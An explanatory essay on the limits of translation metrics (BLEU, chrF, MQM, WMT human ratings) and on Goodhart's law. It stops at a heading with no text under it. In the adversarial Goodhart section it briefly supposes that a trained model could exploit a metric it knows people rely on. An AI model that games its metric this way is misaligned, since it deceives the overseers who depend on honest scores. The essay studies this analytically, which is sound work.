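# Why performance measures for machine translation and general intelligence remain incomplete

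## What it takes for a score to measure an ability

Machine translation uses computers to convert text from one human language into another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. Both fields depend on scores, because developers need to know whether a new system translates better than the old one, and anyone who plans around AGI needs some way to tell how close it is. Researchers have proposed many scores, and some provide a good deal of information, but none measures everything people mean by a good translation or by intelligence.

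Nobody can measure translation ability or general intelligence directly, as one measures length with a ruler. Psychologists, who have the same problem with traits such as personality, call the unobservable quality a *construct*. The observable number that stands in for it is a *proxy*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 tests for large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. It divides a test into the phenomenon of interest, a task, and a metric that scores performance on the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric counts the answers that exactly match the key. School problems may be a narrow sample of mathematical reasoning, and exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong if its format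 is unexpected.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. If two bilingual readers score the same 500 translations and their scores hardly correlate, one reader's score is weak evidence about a translation's quality. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting the letters in a translation gives the same result every time, but the count is useless as a measure of quality.

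Since nobody can lay a score beside the construct itself, the evidence for construct validity is indirect. Psychologists sort it under several headings.

- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct. A test made up only of news stories lacks it if the claim is about translation in general.
- Convergent validity: the score correlates with other tests of the same or a similar thing.
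- Discriminant validity: the score does not correlate with tests of different things. A translation metric that mostly rises with sentence length fails here.
- Criterion validity: the score agrees with an outside standard that people already accept, as when an automatic metric puts translation systems in the same order as human judges do. Where the standard is a later outcome, such as performance in a job, the usual name is predictive validity.

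Reliability limits how high the correlations in that list can be. If two measurements of the same systems correlate at 0.5 because of random error, neither can be expected to correlate above √0.5, or about 0.71, with the systems' true quality.

A score is *incomplete* when it tracks part of a construct and carries no information about the rest. Suppose that a good translation has to be both accurate and fluent, and a program scores only fluency. The score is useful for telling a system that produces incoherent text from one that produces readable prose, but it can't show whether the readable prose is accurate. Adding another thousand sentences to the test would reduce the random error in the fluency score without providing any information about accuracy.

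The worry that fluent translations can hide errors is decades old. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) criticised research groups that were ready to settle for smooth text with a "95%" chance of being correct. He wrote that such output would be "of low quality in a misleading and soothing disguise", because a reader of smooth, grammatical text finds few cues that something is wrong.

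### The box in the pen

Although translation looks like a much narrower skill than intelligence, the case for considering them together goes back to an appendix of the same survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In it, Bar-Hillel argued that no machine working alone could match an average qualified translator. His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a very short story in which a boy, Little John, looks for his toy box and finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and any reader picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel's explanation was that readers know the relative sizes of these things, so they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. That fact is not in the story or the grammar, and it was not in the dictionaries or programs of the time.

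Bar-Hillel considered two ways a machine might settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field, had suggested looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel accepted that this worked for intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge to the page, but not for a machine that has only the page. His colleagues usually replied that they could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought hopeless because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite in number. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such things on the spot, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for a machine that would do the same.

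Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur and that a whole article might contain none. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a service that promised human quality would need a human editor. In an early reply, Masterman (1959) set a lower target. She argued that fully automatic and "reasonably idiomatic" translation was feasible, and proposed to find out what Bar-Hillel's difficult sentences had in common and deal with that.

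Such problems were later called *AI-complete*, meaning that nobody can solve one without first solving all the other hard problems of artificial intelligence, such as how to represent common sense. Ide and Véronis (1998), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, report that researchers had described choosing between senses of a word as AI-complete, and they trace the difficulty to Bar-Hillel's pen example. They add that his argument laid the groundwork for the ALPAC report of 1966, which most accounts blame for the collapse of machine translation research in that decade. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, where a fast method for any one problem would yield a fast method for all the others. The analogy is loose. Attempts to formalise AI-completeness exist, but according to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, which gives machine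 translation as a standard example, people mostly use the term to mean that a problem is very hard.

If translation is AI-complete in the strict sense, a system that translated everything as well as a qualified human would have to be generally intelligent. A complete test of translation would then also be a test of general intelligence.

Large language models support Bar-Hillel's premise that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but they contradict his conclusion that no "existing or imaginable program" could pick the right sense of "pen". *The Box is in the Pen* (He et al., 2020) tested neural translation systems on ambiguities that only common sense resolves. The systems reached 60.1% on reasoning accuracy and 31% on reasoning consistency. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, later confirmed that it helps to build in pretrained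 knowledge, meaning what a model has already absorbed from large amounts of text. Present language models can generally pick the right sense of "pen", and nobody had to write them an encyclopedia. They learned enough about boxes and pens from ordinary text, which Bar-Hillel did not foresee.

The strict reading of "AI-complete" is harder to defend. Neural translation systems were already in wide everyday use when a study by He found their common sense poor, so a system can evidently translate a great deal of text acceptably without much general intelligence. Most sentences don't depend on facts like the size of a toy box, so an average score can hide failures on the ones that do. Suppose one sentence in 200 depends on knowledge of the world. A system that gets every such sentence wrong and all the others right still translates 99.5% of the test correctly. Testers who want to measure performance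 on the remaining 0.5% have to build a test for it. *CRoW* (2023), a set of common-sense tests drawn from practical tasks, includes translations that violate common sense. For its Chinese–English part, annotators identified the knowledge that each wrong translation violates.

Bad measurement is also easier to study in translation than in general intelligence, which has no judge comparable to a bilingual reader. Such a reader can compare a translation with its source and point out the mistakes, and researchers can check a translation metric against those judgments.

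### Goodhart's law

A score that was valid when its designers checked it can stop being valid once people use it to choose or train systems. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In language technology, measures easily become targets. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that the metrics researchers use to grade translations do the same job as the reward models they use to train language models, since both take a text and return a number for its quality. Developers have also used translation metrics for training, and early attempts with word-overlap scores produced text that scored well but did not read fluently.

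*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the paper's basic model, someone cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold. The paper distinguishes four ways this can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

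### Regressional: choosing the best of 100

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the metric (M) equals quality (G) plus random error (E), or M = G + E. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for both high quality and error that happens to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant say this happens with every inexact measure.

Imagine a laboratory that trains 100 versions of a translation system and releases the one with the highest test score. Let quality G and error E be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The correlation between score and quality is

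corr(G, M) = Cov(G, G + E) / (1 × √2) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so the best estimate of quality G given score M is E[G | M] = M/2. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77, and the other half of its apparent lead is luck.

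| Versions to choose from | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if the laboratory could see quality directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing by score was still sensible. An average version has quality 0, and the laboratory obtained 71% of the improvement it would have made if it had known each version's quality. It would be a mistake, though, to report 3.55 as the chosen version's quality. With a larger pool, quality would still account for half of the winning score, but the gap between score and quality would widen.

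The true share of a score, called its reliability, is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)). If the laboratory averaged four measurements with independent errors, the error variance would fall to a quarter and the share would rise to 80%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. With the original single measurement, that means halving the score. The discount corrects the announced score, but it does not change which version wins if all versions have the same error variance.

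This case is mild because the errors are normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M = G + error, with other distributions. When the errors follow a power law, huge errors are rare but far more likely than under a normal distribution. If the errors also have a thicker tail than the goal, the metric and the goal correlate *negatively* among the top scores. A translation metric with such errors would usually be about right but occasionally give an enormous score to nonsense, so in a search through enough candidates, nonsense would fill the top of the list.

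### Extremal, causal and adversarial

Extremal effects come from pushing a score beyond the range in which anyone checked it. Among clumsy translation systems, fluency is a fair guide to accuracy, because a system that garbles the grammar usually garbles the meaning too. Once developers have improved fluency until nearly every sentence is smooth, the small remaining differences may be unrelated to accuracy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of this failure. A formula may be too simple and fit only the range of the original data, or the relationship itself may change, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the extremal and regressional variants to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation, and warns that a sharp change of behaviour is harder to anticipate than a steady error.

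Causal effects arise when someone tries to improve a result by changing something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Complete translations tend to be longer than translations that skip clauses, so length correlates with quality. A developer who makes a system pad its sentences increases length without improving quality. Knowing the original correlation exactly doesn't prevent this, because the intervention breaks it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a model's answers to make a similar point. But it counts selecting long answers as causal, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions and would class a mistake in selection as regressional or extremal, though the distinction is blurred in practice.

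Adversarial effects need a second party with its own aims. Suppose a translation agency pays its contractors by automatic score. A contractor who learns which metric the agency uses can run hundreds of drafts through it and submit the highest-scoring one, however badly it reads. When the incentive itself creates the motive, as it does here, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect. The name comes from the story, perhaps untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. They also describe agents who already had other purposes and exploit a metric because they know somebody will rely on it. A trained model could in principle be such an agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its 2022 models too weak for adversarial strategies and cautioned that its findings might not hold for stronger models.

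The variants often occur together, and a rising score looks the same under all of them. Lucky error is the simplest to expose. If the laboratory in the best-of-100 example retests the winner with independent error, the winner's expected score drops from 3.55 to 1.77. Testing on new passages does not expose the problem with the padded sentences or the contractor's drafts, because the metric will produce the same error on them every time. To catch those, somebody has to judge the translations by a measure that the developer or the contractor has not been optimising.

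## BLEU: scoring a translation by its overlap with a reference

In 2002, the reliable way to find out whether a change had improved a translation system was to have people read its output. This could take months and had to be repeated for each new version. Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu, who worked at IBM, wanted a score that developers could compute every day at almost no cost. Their paper, *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002), proposed comparing a system's output with a *reference translation*, a human translation of the same text. The closer the output is to the reference, the higher its score. BLEU stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy", where "understudy" means a stand-in for human judges.

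### The formula

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Did not approve" is a 3-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = matching n-grams in the output / all n-grams in the output

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, known as clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect 1-gram precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains the word twice, clipping reduces the precision from 4/4 to 2/4.

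BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Matches on single words indicate whether the vocabulary is right, and matches on longer runs indicate whether the words are in a sensible order. One low precision pulls the mean down sharply, and a single zero makes it zero.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs. If the reference is "The committee did not approve the plan on Monday", the fragment "the plan on Monday" has four perfect precisions. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. It equals 1 if the output's length c is greater than the reference's length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The fragment has four words against nine, so its penalty is e^(−1.25), or about 0.29, and so is its score. The whole formula is

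BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Researchers usually multiply it by 100 and speak of BLEU points.

Maja Popović's chrF (2015) applies the same idea to characters. It counts runs of one to six characters and uses recall as well as precision, recall being the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. If P and R are the average precision and recall over the six lengths, then

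chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

with β normally set to 2, which gives recall more weight. A word with the wrong ending loses only part of its credit, which matters in languages where words take many forms. A variant called chrF++ adds single words and word pairs to the count, as Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page for a commercial translation product, explains.

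### Three translations of one sentence

The table scores three translations against the committee sentence, ignoring capital letters.

| Translation | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| The committee did approve the plan on Monday | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| The committee did not approve plan on Monday | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| On Monday the panel rejected the proposal | 0 | 0.31 |

The translation at the top reverses the meaning. All eight of its words occur in the reference, as do six of its seven 2-grams, four of its six 3-grams and two of its five 4-grams. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88, and the score is about 0.61. A translation that instead leaves out "the" before "plan" is merely clumsy, but it has the same four precisions and the same length. It therefore gets the same score, because BLEU gives "not" no more weight than "the".

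"On Monday the panel rejected the proposal" is an acceptable translation, but no run of three words in it matches the reference, so its score is zero. Software often avoids such zeros by *smoothing*, which replaces a zero count with a small number. A common method would raise this score to about 0.12, still far below the score of the sentence with the opposite meaning. chrF gives more partial credit, but its ranking of the translations is similarly bad.

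The underlying difficulty is that a sentence has many correct translations. Koehn (2011) gives ten translations of one Chinese sentence and remarks that the same translators would produce more versions if they saw it again the next day. BLEU's designers tried to allow for this by using several references at once. But a second reference doesn't always help. Adding "On Monday the committee rejected the plan" would raise the panel sentence's first three precisions to 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, but no run of four words would match, so the unsmoothed score would stay at zero. Research teams also seldom pay for several references. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) noted that BLEU was meant for multiple references and large documents, but that researchers commonly used it on single sentences with one reference.

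### Whole test sets

A defender of BLEU can fairly object that it shouldn't be judged by single sentences. BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so one sentence without a matching 4-gram doesn't reduce the total score to zero. A test containing only the reversed sentence and the panel sentence would score 0.35. Over a few thousand sentences, unlucky wording will affect most systems about equally, and the system that more often produces the right words in the right order will usually score higher.

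This reply works when the accidents are random and affect the competing systems alike. It fails if one system consistently words things differently from the reference. It also fails for rare but serious errors, such as a dropped "not", which an average hides just as it hides mistakes on sentences like Bar-Hillel's. Nor does it help someone who needs to know whether a particular contract or medical leaflet is right.

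### Twenty years of criticism

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed how little BLEU constrains word order. Suppose a translation has k words, and b of its adjacent word pairs match a reference. If it is cut between the words of every pair that doesn't match, the pieces can be put in any order without losing a match, which allows (k − b)! arrangements. The paper's example, a machine-translated sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane, has 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs. That gives 8!, or 40,320, arrangements with about the same score, most of them gibberish. Since "when" and "taken" were not in any reference, "black" and "helicopters" could replace them without lowering the score.

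No real system shuffles its phrases at random, and the number of possible arrangements shrinks as translations get closer to the reference. The paper therefore also looked for failures in practice, and found one in the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Judges rated seven Arabic-to-English entries for fluency and for how much of the meaning they kept. The entry they ranked first came sixth by BLEU. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in the ratings for meaning with that entry included (R² = 0.14) and 87% without it. English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. The other six were all statistical systems of one type, trained on the same translated texts, and most of their developers had tuned them for BLEU.

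To see whether the same thing happened with an ordinary automatic system, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, which translated using hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French-to-English text. They trained one statistical system on the full data and the other on a sixty-fourth of it, a fraction chosen so that the second system's BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The paper concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking broad changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems built on very different principles.

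An unusual entry lowered BLEU's correlation with human judgment in 2005, but such entries can also raise it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the results of WMT 2019. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, judged each metric by the Pearson correlation between its scores for whole systems and those from human raters. If one system is very bad, almost any metric will rank it last, and that alone can produce a high correlation even if the metric ranks the rest badly. Mathur and colleagues identified such outliers from the human scores alone, by each system's distance from the median, and recalculated the correlations without them.

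| Translation direction | Number of systems | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers | chrF, all systems | chrF, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22, of which 2 outliers | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| English–Kazakh | 11, of which 2 outliers | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gujarati–English | 11, of which 1 outlier | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In the Gujarati case, most metrics had given the outlier too high a score, so removing it raised the correlation. A correlation of 0.81 still means that BLEU carries a good deal of information about translation quality. It is less useful for choosing between systems of nearly equal quality, which is what most researchers want from it. How well it does that is also hard to measure with only a few systems. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to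 fifth, but perfectly *negatively* for the top four. Mathur and colleagues took this as a sign that four systems are too few for the correlation to mean much, not as proof that BLEU fails on good systems.

Most researchers kept using BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU and about three-quarters used no other automatic metric, although researchers had meanwhile proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better. A growing number of papers drew conclusions from differences in BLEU without a significance test or human evaluation. Many also copied scores from earlier papers without checking that they were comparable. They may not be, because BLEU scores depend on details such as how the software splits text into words. Matt Post wrote SacreBLEU (2018),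 a standard implementation, to address this problem.

"Stop Using BLEU", the report on the WMT22 metrics task, compared automatic metrics with expert ratings of translations in three language pairs and four kinds of text, including news and customer chat. BLEU and chrF agreed with the experts less well than metrics trained on human ratings did.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose system A scores 30.5 BLEU points and system B scores 30.0. A might be ahead only because the test happened to contain sentences that suited it. A significance test can assess this with *bootstrap resampling*, which creates many new test sets by drawing sentences at random from the original, allowing repeats, and checks how often A stays ahead.

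The organisers of the WMT24 metrics task ran significance tests on pairs of systems to find how large a BLEU difference had to be before one could be 80% confident that the test would find it significant. The thresholds were 0.97 points for English–German, 0.93 for English–Spanish and 0.89 for Japanese–Chinese, well above the 0.5 points that many researchers treat as enough. The organisers' findings paper notes that these figures agree with an earlier analysis by Marie (2022).

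A lead of one point is therefore probably not due to the choice of sentences, but human ratings may not show the same lead. The WMT24 organisers also calculated how large a BLEU difference had to be for 80% confidence that human ratings would differ significantly. The thresholds were 5.4 points for English–German, 11 for English–Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese–Chinese, whereas a common rule of thumb says that people notice a difference of 2. These thresholds are rough. When the organisers recalculated them with one system left out at a time, the precision of the English–Spanish threshold ranged from 0 to 100%. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi et al., 2024) used a less strict criterion, that BLEU and human raters pick the same winner 80% of the time, and found a threshold of 2.34 points.

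No single threshold works for all languages, but system A's half-point lead is weak evidence that A would win on another sample of sentences, and weaker evidence that its translations are better. But Mathur and colleagues pointed out that a threshold high enough to exclude false improvements would also reject real ones, since a single good idea rarely gains so many points.

### Where BLEU and chrF are still used

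By 2025 BLEU was no longer central to WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) used it and chrF as baselines for newer metrics. On single passages, both did better than several trained metrics, a surprising result that the organisers could not fully explain.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports other uses for these metrics in that year's competition between translation systems. The organizers used chrF to compare the systems' translations with one another, and kept for human rating the half of the material on which the translations differed most, so as not to pay raters to read near-identical texts. They also used BLEU's 4-gram precision to measure how much of the source text a system had copied instead of translating. It doesn't matter here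 that BLEU doesn't measure meaning, because copying can be detected from overlap alone.

For most languages, the organisers chose which systems human raters would see by combining trained metrics with judgments from large language models. For Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, they used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the more advanced metrics work for these languages, and those metrics agreed unusually poorly on them. chrF++ needs a reference translation but no training data, and the organisers had references for both languages. The metrics agreed similarly poorly on Marathi, but the organisers had no reference for it, so they had to keep the metrics that don't need one.

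Using chrF++ avoids relying on trained metrics, whose error is unknown, but it has the known weaknesses of counting overlap. It is hard to tell how well this worked for Maasai because the human evaluation provides little to check chrF++ against. The best Maasai system averaged only 11.5 out of 100, and the raters' scores correlated with one another at just 0.17.

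## Human ratings as the standard for translation quality

Researchers evaluate translation metrics by comparing their scores with human ratings. WMT's organisers also use human ratings to decide the final ranking in their competition between translation systems. When they released the automatic scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they announced that a human evaluation, "which is more reliable", would supersede them. The automatic scores were probably more reliable in the strict sense of consistency, since most metrics give the same translation the same score every time. The organisers meant that human judgments are closer to actual quality. That is usually a fair assumption, but the Maasai raters hardly agreed with one another, and matching poor ratings is only weak evidence that a metric works.

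### From five-point scales to marked errors

In early evaluations, raters gave each translation two scores out of five, one for *adequacy* (how much of the original meaning it kept) and one for *fluency* (how well it read). They found it hard to judge the two separately and to use the scale consistently. WMT then turned to ranking. According to *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), raters from 2008 to 2016 ranked five translations of each sentence from best to worst. Ranking avoids disagreements about what a 3 means, but it can't show whether the best translation is any good.

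*Direct assessment* went back to absolute scores. The rater sees one translation at a time and places it on a scale from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers usually standardise the scores by subtracting the rater's own average m and dividing by the rater's standard deviation s:

z = (x − m) / s

After standardisation, a 65 from a strict rater whose scores average 50 and a 90 from a lenient rater whose scores average 75 both become 1.5, if each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 10. This correction works only if both raters saw material of similar quality. Direct assessment is quick and needs little training, so organisers could hire crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

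Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes much longer. A trained rater marks each error in the translation, assigns it to a category such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and rates it minor or major. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021), a translation normally loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so one major and two minor errors give a score of −7. A minor punctuation error subtracts only 0.1, and a passage so bad that the rater can't identify separate errors subtracts 25.

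MQM handles the committee sentence from the last section far better than BLEU did. "The committee did approve the plan on Monday" reverses the meaning and would lose 5 points, while the version that drops "the" before "plan" would lose 1. "On Monday the panel rejected the proposal", which had a BLEU score of zero, would lose little or nothing. But the weights are a convention. Five clumsy phrases lose as many points as one reversed decision, and few readers of committee minutes would consider them equally bad. The highest possible score is zero, so a graceful sentence scores no higher than a merely correct one.

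Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the two methods. The rater marks errors as minor or major without sorting them into categories, then gives a score from 0 to 100. No formula connects the marks to the score. Marking the errors is meant to make the rater read closely before choosing a number.

### The human-parity dispute

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated single sentences by direct assessment and showed no significant preference between the best systems' output and professional translations that Microsoft had commissioned.

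Under this definition, parity is easier to reach with a weaker experiment. If raters are careless or few, their scores will be noisy, and a real difference may not reach statistical significance. Two groups soon repeated the comparison with changes that made differences easier to detect.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between machine and human translations, showing some of them isolated sentences and others whole documents. For adequacy, the translators who saw single sentences preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, which is not a significant difference. Those who saw whole documents preferred the human in 52% of cases and the machine in 37%. Some errors, such as a name whose spelling changes halfway through an article, can't be noticed in a single sentence. For fluency,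 the translators preferred the human version in both conditions.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018) examined the test's "Chinese" source text, half of which had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the language it came from, so it is easier to translate back into English than text first written in Chinese. On the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine's. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and they saw a larger gap between the human and machine translations. Some of the human translations also had serious faults, which had made them easier for the machine to match.

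Microsoft's claim was therefore too broad, though the sentence-level result for adequacy still held when professionals rated the translations. The argument resumed after the organisers of WMT 2019 reported parity or better for three translation directions. Toral's *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) objected that the raters had seen too little context, that many were not skilled translators, and that some had judged against a reference translation instead of the source. After a new evaluation, Toral rejected all the claims except parity for English–German.

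Freitag and colleagues compared WMT's crowd workers with professional translators. The professionals used MQM to mark errors in ten of the best entries from WMT 2020, including human translations, for English–German and Chinese–English, with the whole document in view. They ranked the entries quite differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. So when a metric disagreed with crowd ratings in those years, the metric was sometimes more accurate, and crowd workers' errors may explain part of the poor agreement that researchers blamed on metrics.

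### How far raters agree

Professional raters disagree too. At WMT25 the correlation between raters' scores ran from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, according to the findings paper by Kocmi and colleagues. By the square-root rule from the first section, a single Maasai rater's scores can't be expected to correlate with true quality above about 0.41. Averaging helps if the raters' errors are independent. The average of k raters who correlate at r has a reliability of

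k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between raters is 0.17, it would take the average of about 20 raters' scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.96 does not prove that the ratings are good. Raters agree easily when some translations are excellent and others hopeless, and raters who share a mistaken idea of what counts as an error will also agree.

Professional annotators can give the same translation very different scores. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, ten annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. When Tencent's automatic judge scored each translation ten times, the average standard deviation was 3.31 points, and Tencent concluded that the judge was far more consistent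 than people.

This comparison favours the program, which Tencent was promoting. Ten people will differ more than ten runs of one program, and those runs will repeat any bias the program has. A fairer comparison would be with one person who rates the same translation again. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, measured this for English–Japanese and found that a rater's two scores for one translation differed by between 5 and 14 points on average, depending on the set-up. The program would probably still be more consistent. Tencent also checked how often each rater preferred the same translation as a panel of experts. The annotators did so in 54.7% of pairs on average and the program in 59.91%, but three of the ten annotators agreed with the panel more often than the program did.

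How much annotators disagree also depends on which quality they are judging. Gao and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of Chinese translations and asked which was better, with ties allowed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Criterion | English–Chinese | Russian–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.66 | 0.81 |
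| Fluency | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Consistency of style | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Overall quality | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Agreement was lowest on style in both directions. Gao and colleagues say agreement was generally good because choosing between two translations is simpler than scoring one.

Inconsistent ratings also cause problems for anyone who trains a model on them. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a translation model from the company Cohere to detect errors. Training on human annotations alone barely improved on the baseline. They suspected that the annotations were inconsistent and switched to ones made by another model. The lead author helps to organise WMT, so this criticism of human annotations came from within the field.

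### Human translations and style at WMT25

The WMT25 evaluation followed most of the advice that came out of the parity dispute. Its professional raters saw passages in context, and every source text was originally written in the source language. The raters used MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese and ESA for the other pairs. The organisers grouped the entries into clusters whose scores differed significantly. Human translations reached the top cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that they had done so in 7 of 11 pairs a year earlier. The language pairs and texts changed between the two years, so the drop is only weak evidence of a trend.

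Judged by the errors that raters mark, machines may well have done better than the human translations in this test in most of these languages. This doesn't show that machines translate better than people in general, because each text had only one human version, made under ordinary commercial conditions, and a different translator might have done better. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which analyzes eight WMT24 entries, also puts machine systems ahead of the human reference on accuracy. It warns that different rating methods produce inconsistent rankings, which make it hard to name a best system.

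The number of clusters also depends on the rating method. On that sample, the official ESA scores put seven of the eight entries in one cluster. The team that developed the refined method got six clusters when it repeated ESA and seven when it used the refined method. Closer inspection therefore separated entries that had tied under the official ratings, much as Microsoft's parity had faded when professionals read whole documents. More clusters are not always better, because raters can consistently prefer something that has little to do with quality.

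The scores also leave little room at the top of the scale. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) took the best-rated translation of each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT25 and found that these averaged 94.2 out of 100 over seven language pairs, and 98.9 for English–Chinese. Choosing the highest score favours lucky ratings, as with the best of 100 versions in the first section, so the true average must be lower. Still, a rater who has given a competent translation 98 can give at most two more points to one that is much better written.

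A method that only subtracts points for errors favours a cautious system, since a literal rendering gives the rater less to object to than a bold one that succeeds most of the time. In a small experiment that re-annotated the Serbian translations, a rater who also rewarded idiomatic passages ranked some of the systems differently. This is weak evidence because it reflects one rater's taste, and the low agreement on style that Gao and colleagues reported suggests that another rater might have rewarded different passages. But the change came from adding a quality that most people would count as part of good translation.

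Literary texts received the highest scores of any text type at WMT25, although many translators would call fiction among the hardest things to translate. This may be because error marking doesn't measure style, so a translation in flat but correct prose has few errors to mark.

The choice of texts offers a second explanation. The organisers used a program to select the hardest news, speech and social media texts, but they didn't have enough literary material to do this for fiction. The English literary text was the first two chapters of a single amateur story from a fan-fiction site. It may have been easy to translate, and the results don't show how much each cause contributed. Speech scored lowest, which the organisers attributed to errors in the automatic transcripts given to the systems. Human translators working from Czech had first corrected the transcripts against the video, so they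 had better source text than many of the systems.

### Rating several translations together

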